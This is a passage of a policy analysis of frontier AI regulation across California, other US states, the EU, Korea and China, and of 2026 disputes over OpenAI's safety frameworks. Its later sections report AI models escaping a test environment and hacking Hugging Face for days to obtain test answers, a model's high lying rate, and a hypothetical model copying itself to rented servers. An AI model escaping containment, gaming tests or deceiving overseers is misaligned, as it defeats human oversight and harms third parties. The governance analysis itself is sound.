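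Some opponents object to states setting national policy. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer warned that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation", since companies would have to follow whichever large state was the most aggressive. He was worried about the more than 1,000 AI bills then pending across the country, and his objection is strong for most of them. It is weaker for the frontier laws, because New York and Illinois copied California's and the fines went down in the process. Still, voters in other states had no say in the wording, and Congress could give them one.

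Others object that the template is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom's verdict that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". A weak state law does limited damage, because another state can add to it, as Illinois did with audits. If a federal statute used the same words and preempted state law, states could no longer require more. Much of the argument about whether to nationalise California's text is about preemption, but Congress could adopt the text without it by setting national minimums and letting states exceed them.

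Congress has tried to override state AI laws without agreeing on a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after 17 Republican governors had opposed the idea. Schneier, in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, describes how the proposal returned that autumn, first as a possible addition to the defence bill and then as a draft executive order. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stay in force unless Congress or a court displaces them.

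The most developed proposal in 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would create a federal framework and suspend, for three years after enactment, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027 and it covered the Illinois act, the first audits could not begin until July 2030. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

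Senator Maria Cantwell's autumn framework has revived the same argument. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it preempts state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks the results could bring a federal standard closer.

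The White House has meanwhile gone back to voluntary promises. In October 2026, it and several leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation and lists questions it leaves open. A voluntary document can't preempt a statute. If a developer copied the new commitments into its frontier AI framework, however, California's attorney general could enforce them.

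If Congress passes a law without preempting the states, the amount of duplication left will depend on its details. California and New York can accept a federal system of incident reporting in place of their own. In Illinois, compliance with suitable federal requirements can satisfy the whole act, but only if those requirements include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

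## 2025 to 2026: making texts work together across legal systems

Illinois uses deemed compliance, a clause under which meeting one text counts as meeting another, when it accepts compliance with federal requirements in place of its own. Drafters can also save developers from doing the same work twice by copying a text, citing a common technical standard, publishing a crosswalk (a table that matches the requirements of one text with those of another) or agreeing on a shared format for reports. Someone has to maintain all five techniques after the drafters have finished.

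### Five techniques

The simplest way to make laws work together is to copy the text. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that New York's law has "nearly identical text" to California's, so a developer can learn one definition of catastrophic risk and apply it in both states. This works as long as officials in both states interpret the text the same way and each legislature follows the other's amendments. Borrowing only part of a text is riskier. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations partly because American law used that figure. But the government also added two conditions, so the same threshold can cover fewer models in Korea than in California.

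Medical device regulation shows how two legal systems can cite one technical standard. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required manufacturers to follow ISO 13485, an international standard on quality management, and the EU recognises a European edition of it. A manufacturer can therefore run one quality system for both markets, but the FDA still carries out its own inspections and doesn't accept an ISO certificate in their place.

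This technique needs a standard that covers the duty and a law that gives the standard some effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that in the EU, a product that complies with an officially listed standard has a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to disprove compliance. Legislators also have to decide which edition to cite. A specific edition may become obsolete, while a reference to "the current edition" lets a standards body change the law's content without a legislative vote.

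Deemed compliance needs someone with authority to decide that two texts are equivalent. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission did this in 2013, when it compared its rules for swap dealers with those of six other jurisdictions, including the EU and Japan, and let dealers there meet many American requirements by following comparable rules at home. South Korea's draft AI decree of September 2025 applied the idea within one country. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that companies operating AI in sensitive areas, such as health care and lending, could rely on substantially similar measures they had taken under other laws. A company using another company's system could also rely on the developer's measures if it hadn't substantially changed what the system did. A foreign regulator would need both a clause like this and access to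 the records behind the compliance it was accepting.

Anyone can make a crosswalk, but it has no legal effect unless a regulator gives it one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares Korea's act with the EU's AI Act. Next to the EU's rules on telling people they are dealing with AI, it lists a Korean duty to send risk assessments to a minister, with a warning that this is "not strictly a transparency obligation for the end-user". Without that warning, a compliance team might assume that one document would satisfy both requirements.

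Crosswalks are easy to get wrong. In August 2026 the trade association BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, compared foreign incident definitions in its comments on a draft Korean notice. Its summary of California's "critical safety incident" includes thefts of model weights that damage only property. That matches the broader definition in California's whistleblower provisions, but the reporting duty covers weight thefts only when they cause death or bodily injury. A company relying on the summary would report more than it has to, while a summary that was too narrow would leave incidents unreported.

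The International Atomic Energy Agency has the best-known shared reporting format. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that its standard vocabulary for classifying incidents lets people in different organisations interpret a report without renegotiating the terms in a crisis. The agency's public scale has seven levels, but regulators using it can still rate the same event differently. Within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, France's regulator rated it level 6 while Japan's still rated it level 4. Japan raised its rating to 7 a month later.

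In February 2025, the OECD launched a shared questionnaire for AI developers to describe how they follow a code of conduct agreed by the G7. Answering is voluntary, and the questions don't concern individual incidents. Developers could also share a format for arguments about safety. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reusable templates that separate each claim from the argument and evidence behind it. They observe that teams may mean substantially different things by a "robustness claim". A shared template would at least expose the difference.

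### Four ways to define a model, a harm and an incident

These techniques save the most work when the underlying definitions match. The EU, California, South Korea and China all regulate advanced AI, but they differ on what needs regulating.

| | European Union | California | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | A general-purpose model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations, the most advanced technology, and a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights | Any public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
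| Covered harm | Large-scale harm; the Code names weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Harm to life, body or fundamental rights | Binding rules cover content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability; guidance adds weapons and loss of control |
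| Reportable incident | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | Four kinds, two of which require death or bodily injury | Draft: harm to a person, or serious harm to public safety, from a malfunction "or a similar cause" | Guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity |

The EU also has lighter duties for general-purpose models, starting at about 10^23 operations, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The Korean column relies mainly on BSA's account of the act and the draft notice, and the Chinese column on Zhang and colleagues.

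Suppose Example Labs trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it to the public in all four places. In the EU, that is five times the threshold, so the company has to assess and mitigate systemic risk unless it can show that the model poses none. In California, it is half the threshold, so Example Labs doesn't even have to publish a transparency report. The chatbot is also below the threshold for Korea's safety duties. In China, the company's duties don't depend on compute. It must register the chatbot and pass a security assessment before release because a popular chatbot could influence public opinion.

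The result in Korea would change if a Korean customer trained the model further with another 6 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the model also met the other two conditions. The draft notice would then give the customer the full set of duties, including assessing risks from the original training. BSA objects that the customer never saw the training data or the original test results, and that Example Labs, which has both, would have no duties. This is a fair criticism of copying a compute threshold without deciding who should be responsible for each part of the compute.

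The mismatch has already affected models. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the Korean government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met its criteria when the act took effect. By then, the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied for more than five months. Korea's requirement of the "most advanced" technology is as ambiguous as the "current" frontier in the White House pledge. A model might therefore fall outside the law when a rival releases a better one, even though it has not become any safer.

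Even when all the laws cover a model, they define incidents differently. An AI agent maintaining a power company's software might malfunction and black out a city for a day, injuring nobody but causing $200 million in property damage. Under the European Code, a signatory would have 15 days to report serious harm to property, or two days if the disruption to infrastructure counted as irreversible. California would probably require no report, since nobody was hurt and the damage was a fifth of the threshold. Korea's draft would probably treat the blackout as serious harm to public safety, with a first report due within 24 hours, a second within seven days of the first and a full account within 15. A shared form would help Example Labs with the paperwork, but the company would still have to work out which governments to send it to.

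Korea's deadline is the shortest of these, but the act's penalties are weak. According to Jie, the government planned a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions. After that, a company would be fined only if it ignored an order to correct a problem. The fine would be at most 30 million won (about $20,300), while California's penalties can be nearly fifty times higher.

In China, the gap is between binding rules and guidance. The Interim Measures of 2023 require registration and security assessment, and a recommended national standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to test for, mostly about content, fairness and individual rights. Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require developers to keep frontier safety policies, with capability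 thresholds and planned safeguards, as part of China's existing emergency system.

They see global convergence on such policies, and some evidence supports this. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. These closely resemble the thresholds in American company policies. Developers' conduct has converged less. None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published the framework it promised, and a Concordia survey found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

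### One document for California and the EU

A developer can also write one document to cover more than one legal system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers both California's SB 53 and the European Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the new document as applying the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

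The document has a different legal status in California and the EU. In California it is OpenAI's frontier AI framework, so the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. In the EU it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework, which OpenAI submits to the AI Office. The text California can enforce is therefore only as detailed as a European summary, and the attorney general can't easily enforce a testing step that OpenAI described only in the longer version. The brevity matters little to the AI Office, which has the full framework and can compare it with the Code.

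OpenAI uses one word, "systemic", for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. This shortens the text but may extend some promises beyond the law that prompted them. Harmful manipulation, such as election interference, is on the EU's list but not in California's definition. Since OpenAI writes that its risk assessments cover all "systemic" risks, California's attorney general could argue that the company has promised Californians an assessment of manipulation too. OpenAI would reply that SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, so the attorney general can't enforce the rest of the document. METR avoided this problem in its example framework by marking which sentences come from which law.

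The promise on manipulation has little substance in practice. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls manipulation "exploratory" and thinks it can handle it better by monitoring models after release.

The difference in casualty thresholds is more troubling. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses. California's statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 300 would be far above the statutory threshold but below OpenAI's fatality threshold.

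OpenAI could defend the definition well in court, because the figures illustrate a broader phrase, "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and the introduction states that "systemic" covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. A judge would probably interpret the definition as including injuries. But someone who designs a test from it could reasonably check whether a model might help to kill 51 people and overlook a weapon that mostly maims. The figures are also awkward for the AI Office, because the AI Act sets no minimum number of deaths. A model that corrupted an election could pose a systemic risk without killing anyone, yet the document's only concrete measure of severity comes from American law.

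The clause on internal deployment leaves out more. OpenAI applies its processes to the models it releases, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Code calls for assessment throughout a model's life. If OpenAI used a powerful model internally for six months without assessing it, the attorney general would have to show that this was one of the "some cases". The attorney general might find it easier to argue that the document fails to describe something the statute requires. The AI Office could rely on the Code's wider wording, though it is disputed whether the AI Act covers models that never go on the market.

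The tiers also lack specific consequences. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons repeats a threshold from the Preparedness Framework, including its useful comparison with the tools of 2021. There, reaching the threshold triggers particular safeguards. The new document keeps the condition of this if-then commitment but replaces the specific response with an open norm. A model that reaches tier 2 or 3 triggers "appropriate" mitigations, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels.

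OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment. If the attorney general wanted to argue that the stricter voluntary promises are also part of OpenAI's legal framework, this would be the obvious passage to quote. OpenAI could answer that it named only one document as its framework under SB 53, and that describing a practice is not the same as promising to follow it.

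Where the two laws have different requirements, the document is sometimes clearer because OpenAI addresses them separately. It names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for the Code, so each regulator knows which company to pursue. Readers can also see which commitments apply only in Europe, because OpenAI limits its rules on updating model reports to models covered by the AI Act and promises a remediation plan for lapses from the Code but not from SB 53.

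The section on incidents is probably the best model for other developers. OpenAI has one internal response plan with broad definitions. Staff first investigate anything that might be a safety incident, then check whether each applicable law requires a report and by when. If Korea's notice took effect, the company could add a check for it at the end of the process without redesigning the process. The public text contains no deadlines, but this matters little here because the laws set them.

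OpenAI's change clause uses the more relaxed timing that SB 53 permits, with a log of material changes and the reasons for them published within 30 days after an update. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish company's board receive the updates "for oversight", but the text doesn't require either to approve them. OpenAI's legal department decides which updates the document needs. This is a sensible way to keep up with several bodies of law, but it gives outside regulators no say before a commitment changes.

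### The missing technical standard

OpenAI says its approach is "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on managing AI. It makes a much firmer claim about information security, where it reports certification under ISO 27001. The weaker wording for ISO/IEC 42001 is appropriate, because that standard is of little use to a regulator worried about catastrophe.

The standard dates from 2023 and, as the OECD (2026) summarises it, sets requirements for "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" an AI management system. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, select controls, audit itself and have its managers review the results. These requirements apply equally to a frontier developer and to a shop that uses a chatbot. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard doesn't list dangerous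 capabilities, specify how to test for them or set a level at which a developer must stop. Example Labs could sell a model that helps novices make weapons and still hold a valid certificate, if it followed its own documented process in deciding to sell it.

The certificate still has some value, though it can't replace a judgement about the model. An auditor will have checked that the company has assigned responsibilities and keeps records, which helps to supply the evidence element that many safety commitments lack.

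European officials found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable even for more ordinary AI. The European Commission explains that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted the new standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). They have also proposed adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, according to iTeh Standards' listing for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission reviews it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, so adoption alone would not be enough.

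All of this work concerns high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, and it is late. In October 2025 the European bodies took measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including forming a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures "exceptional".

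Standards for frontier models will take longer. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has put off launching standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first. There is a decent case for the delay, because a standard that took three years to write would describe three-year-old testing methods, and experience with the Code should show which of its open norms cause trouble. But until a standard exists, other countries have none to cite, and signatories of the Code lack the presumption of conformity that a recognised standard would bring.

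The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company safety frameworks with risk management standards. The frameworks address the critical risks of frontier AI but lack common terms and structure. The standards have well-developed terms, but the AI versions were designed before general-purpose models and are updated less often than the frameworks. A useful frontier standard would have to address the risks covered by the company frameworks using the terms of the existing standards.

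Two projects from 2026 make some progress toward texts that work together across legal systems. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise how people benchmark and red-team generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that delegates from more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, considered the proposal at a meeting that April. Agreement on how to run a test would make results comparable across borders, even if governments disagreed about which results are acceptable.

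The American project focuses on frontier models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants in June to help write a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", covering dangers such as advanced cyber and biological threats. INCITS, an accredited American standards developer, runs the project, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has publicly promoted it. Developers know more about these models than anyone else, so their involvement is hard to avoid, but a standard they dominated could just describe what they already do. If a legislature then cited that standard, their existing practice would become the legal minimum.

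### Compatible procedures, and the pull of the weakest text

Mengesha argues that governments and companies should tell one another what they would do if something went wrong, without waiting for common rules. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is will not soon agree on how much prevention to require, but they can still share their plans for responding. Nuclear safety, public health and the protection of critical infrastructure all rely on such arrangements, in which participants promise in advance to notify one another, use compatible procedures and have a standing place to meet.

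For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would then compare the plans. If the scenario were a model copying itself to rented servers, Example Labs might plan to ask the cloud company to shut the servers down within an hour, while the cloud company might plan to wait for a court order. Each plan looks responsible on its own, but comparing them would reveal the conflict before a real incident.

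The proposal doesn't require participants to share a definition of catastrophic risk, which is useful because the EU, California, Korea and China don't share one. Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially without legal commitment. In treaties, however, Poirier and Hoffman found no evidence that transparency alone makes parties comply. Mengesha's plan does include possible sanctions, such as a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

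Part of Mengesha's evidence also supports common rules. In laboratory games about climate change, players must together contribute enough to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it to succeed. Mengesha concludes that players need to see one another's intended responses, but a legislator could just as well conclude that somebody should set the threshold.

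The main objection to compatibility is that legal systems can converge on the weakest text. A company facing several deadlines can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest, but it would rather have that one lengthened. For example, Korea's September 2025 draft allowed seven days to report a serious incident, but the August 2026 version required a first report within 24 hours. In its comments on the Korean notice, BSA asked the ministry to "align" this deadline with longer ones in the EU and California. It also wanted the clock to start only when a company had confirmed an incident, so a slow investigation would delay the report.

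Whether Korea's deadline is aligned with other laws depends on which deadlines are compared. BSA cited California's 15 days but not the 72 hours in the New York and Illinois laws, both of which had passed by then. For the EU, it used the deadlines for high-risk systems, although the Code sets separate deadlines for the most capable models, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Korea could lengthen its deadline to three days and still claim alignment with two American states.

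BSA's other objections are stronger. Fifteen days is a short time to find the cause of a complicated failure, and a company that rushes may report the wrong cause. The draft also defines risk so broadly that minor errors might count as incidents, and BSA warns that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks. Korea could meet both objections by narrowing the definition and allowing more time for the final report, while keeping the 24-hour notice. A first notice needs only a few facts, and California already requires one within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

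Developers' own promises can weaken in the same way. Clauses like OpenAI's on careless competitors are transparent and respond to what others do, as Mengesha recommends, but they coordinate by relaxing a commitment. A deemed-compliance clause can guard against this by setting a minimum standard, as Illinois does with its condition on equivalent audits. Korea could likewise accept a foreign incident report that arrives within 24 hours but refuse one that arrives on the fifteenth day.

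## 2026: disputes and incidents that tested the wording

Korea's ministry could still edit its draft after reading the objections, but in 2026 watchdog groups and eventually California's attorney general held OpenAI to text it had already published. Much of the argument in four cases between February and November was about a few phrases in OpenAI's documents and California's statute.

### February: GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

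OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for five weeks. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release, the rating was a precaution. The model had reached the preset score on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 80 percent of a set of simulated attacks, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI couldn't rule out High capability because of these scores, though it didn't consider them proof of it.

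A High rating for cybersecurity triggers several safeguards, which OpenAI lists in one column of a table. The disputed entry calls for safeguards "against misalignment", at the High standard illustrated in Appendix C.2, whenever the company uses the model internally on a large scale. It doesn't mention autonomy. Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, rather than a person who misuses one.

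The next column, which describes the risks, does mention long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI writes there that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past the company's technical safeguards might undermine its ability to track and limit every other risk.

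| | A High rating is enough | The model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support this | The safeguards column, which has no such condition | The risk column, which has one |
| Effect of showing that a model lacks autonomy | It helps to prove that the safeguards are sufficient | No misalignment safeguards are due |
| Effect of not knowing | OpenAI needs other safeguards | The duty may never begin |
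| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards due for large-scale internal use | None due, on OpenAI's assessment |

OpenAI chose the reading in the right-hand column, and there is a reasonable case for it. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the framework's process for choosing safeguards starts by identifying how a risk could plausibly arise. If a model can't act for long without direction, a safeguard against that has little purpose.

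The other reading fits the text better. OpenAI's drafters wrote conditions into the safeguards column when they wanted them, limiting one safeguard to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment. More importantly, Appendix C.2, which the disputed entry cites, lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient, and names an evaluation of long-range autonomy as the evidence for it. This part of the appendix would serve almost no purpose if the duty applied only to models that already had the ability.

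Under that reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to demonstrate this and was poorly placed to do so. OpenAI concedes in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and used substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. It also concedes that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

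The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in its test of multi-stage operations. OpenAI had chosen the stricter rating when faced with this kind of uncertainty about cybersecurity, but it chose to do less about autonomy.

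The company said in a note in the same system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when both abilities were present. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions but did not change the published sentence.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments and therefore violated SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company said it was "confident" in its compliance. A spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added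 that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model.

A court might not resolve the ambiguity in OpenAI's wording in the company's favor. In contract cases, judges often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for company frameworks, but it does direct courts to construe the act liberally, and a company that chose the words itself would have a weak argument that it lacked fair notice. Before the state could win, though, a court would have had to decide that the Preparedness Framework was the binding text in February, because OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it now names as its framework under SB 53.

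No court has considered any of this. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

A duty that depends on finding a dangerous ability also gives a company a reason not to find it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's experts did in February. But a company that has no duty until it finds an ability has little reason to hurry to develop a good test for it.

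A numerical threshold would have helped, though perhaps not enough. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit, much as companies had signed leases for 74 percent of an asset's life. Still, because the limit was a number, the only question left was which models it covered.

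### July: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed that two models were involved, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The California Attorney General later alleged that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it.

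OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Several experts thought the break-in showed capabilities at the next level, Critical, at which the company had promised to "halt further development". Nolan (2026) collected their arguments in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if, told only the broad aim, it can plan a whole cyberattack and carry it out, using "novel strategies" against "hardened targets".

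A single break-in, however serious, can't prove that the models can exploit flaws of every severity in many systems. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models were at Critical on a plain reading, but he accepted that the phrase "of all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI could argue that the models would have to exploit the most severe class of flaw, perhaps repeatedly, to reach that level.

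The ability to plan and carry out an attack is a closer match. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had, if anything, less direction than the threshold describes. It is less clear whether the target was "hardened" and the strategy "novel", because OpenAI defines neither word. "Novel" could mean new to the model, to OpenAI's security staff or to the world, and an assessor who wanted to avoid the rating could insist on the last.

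OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked.

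Even a clear finding that a model was Critical would have required OpenAI to "halt" development only until it had "specified" Critical safeguards. If a finished specification was ready on the day of the finding, the halt could end the same day, before anyone had built the safeguards. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and OpenAI judges whether they do. The finding has no deadline, so a company could take two months to decide whether a model is Critical and continue training it in the meantime.

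Critics might have done better to rely on the clause that requires additional safeguards during development for models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" Critical capability. It covers models that OpenAI only expects to cross the threshold, so the company couldn't avoid the duty by disputing the meaning of "novel".

The break-in also revived the February argument, and this time OpenAI's own reading worked against the company. It had said that misalignment safeguards were due when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and the models had reportedly operated by themselves for days. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI's best answer is probably that a test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", another phrase it left undefined. That defence would be awkward, because Appendix C.2 treats a model's attempt to escape its container as evidence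 that the model doesn't reliably follow instructions.

OpenAI changed its practice over the following weeks. In August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its next model, Astra, had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, rather than halting development altogether. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company considered Critical. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

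OpenAI based that designation on evidence about Astra gathered since an earlier assessment, so it doesn't settle whether the July models were Critical. It does show that the company was willing to apply its highest rating, and that a Critical rating and a release can come within days of each other. If OpenAI had already specified its Critical safeguards when it made the finding, it had no remaining obligation under its promise to halt.

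### Why California's definition didn't cover it

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said a break-in by escaped AI agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Comparing the break-in with the four kinds of incident in the act shows how it could fall outside them.

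| Kind of incident | What fits | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft | Little, unless the agents reached a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | OpenAI's agents acted outside its control for days | Death or bodily injury |
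| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | The agents got around controls | Deception of OpenAI, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The event meets every criterion for loss of control, the obvious category, except injury. An agent could break into a hundred companies without triggering a report under this definition, as long as nobody got hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion.

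The deception category leaves the most room for argument because it doesn't require any injury. Callahan, in *OpenAI’s Rogue Agent Breach Exposes a Regulatory Vacuum California Can’t Close*, argues that the reporting duty doesn't cover failures of containment during evaluations. But the statute excludes only evaluations designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. It is harder to establish whether the models deceived anyone, since a model can escape containment without misleading anyone. To bring the July event into this category, the state would need evidence that the models created a false impression, for example by disguising their activity, and would also have to show that this behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

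*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same event was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although future incidents may not be. The European Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not anyone is injured, though some lawyers think the Act exempts what happened during testing.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed, told Pho that the governor should have signed the original. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

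### September: the missing risk tiers

On 14 September, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a new allegation by the Midas Project that OpenAI had not assigned a risk tier from its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, to three later models: the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September). The group counted at least three violations of SB 53.

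The allegation depends on what OpenAI promised to do with the tiers. The key sentence is "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". A lawyer for the company would stress "where appropriate and practicable". The Midas Project can point to two nearby sentences that have no such qualifier. OpenAI writes that when deciding whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", and that for cyberattacks it uses the tiers "for decision-making".

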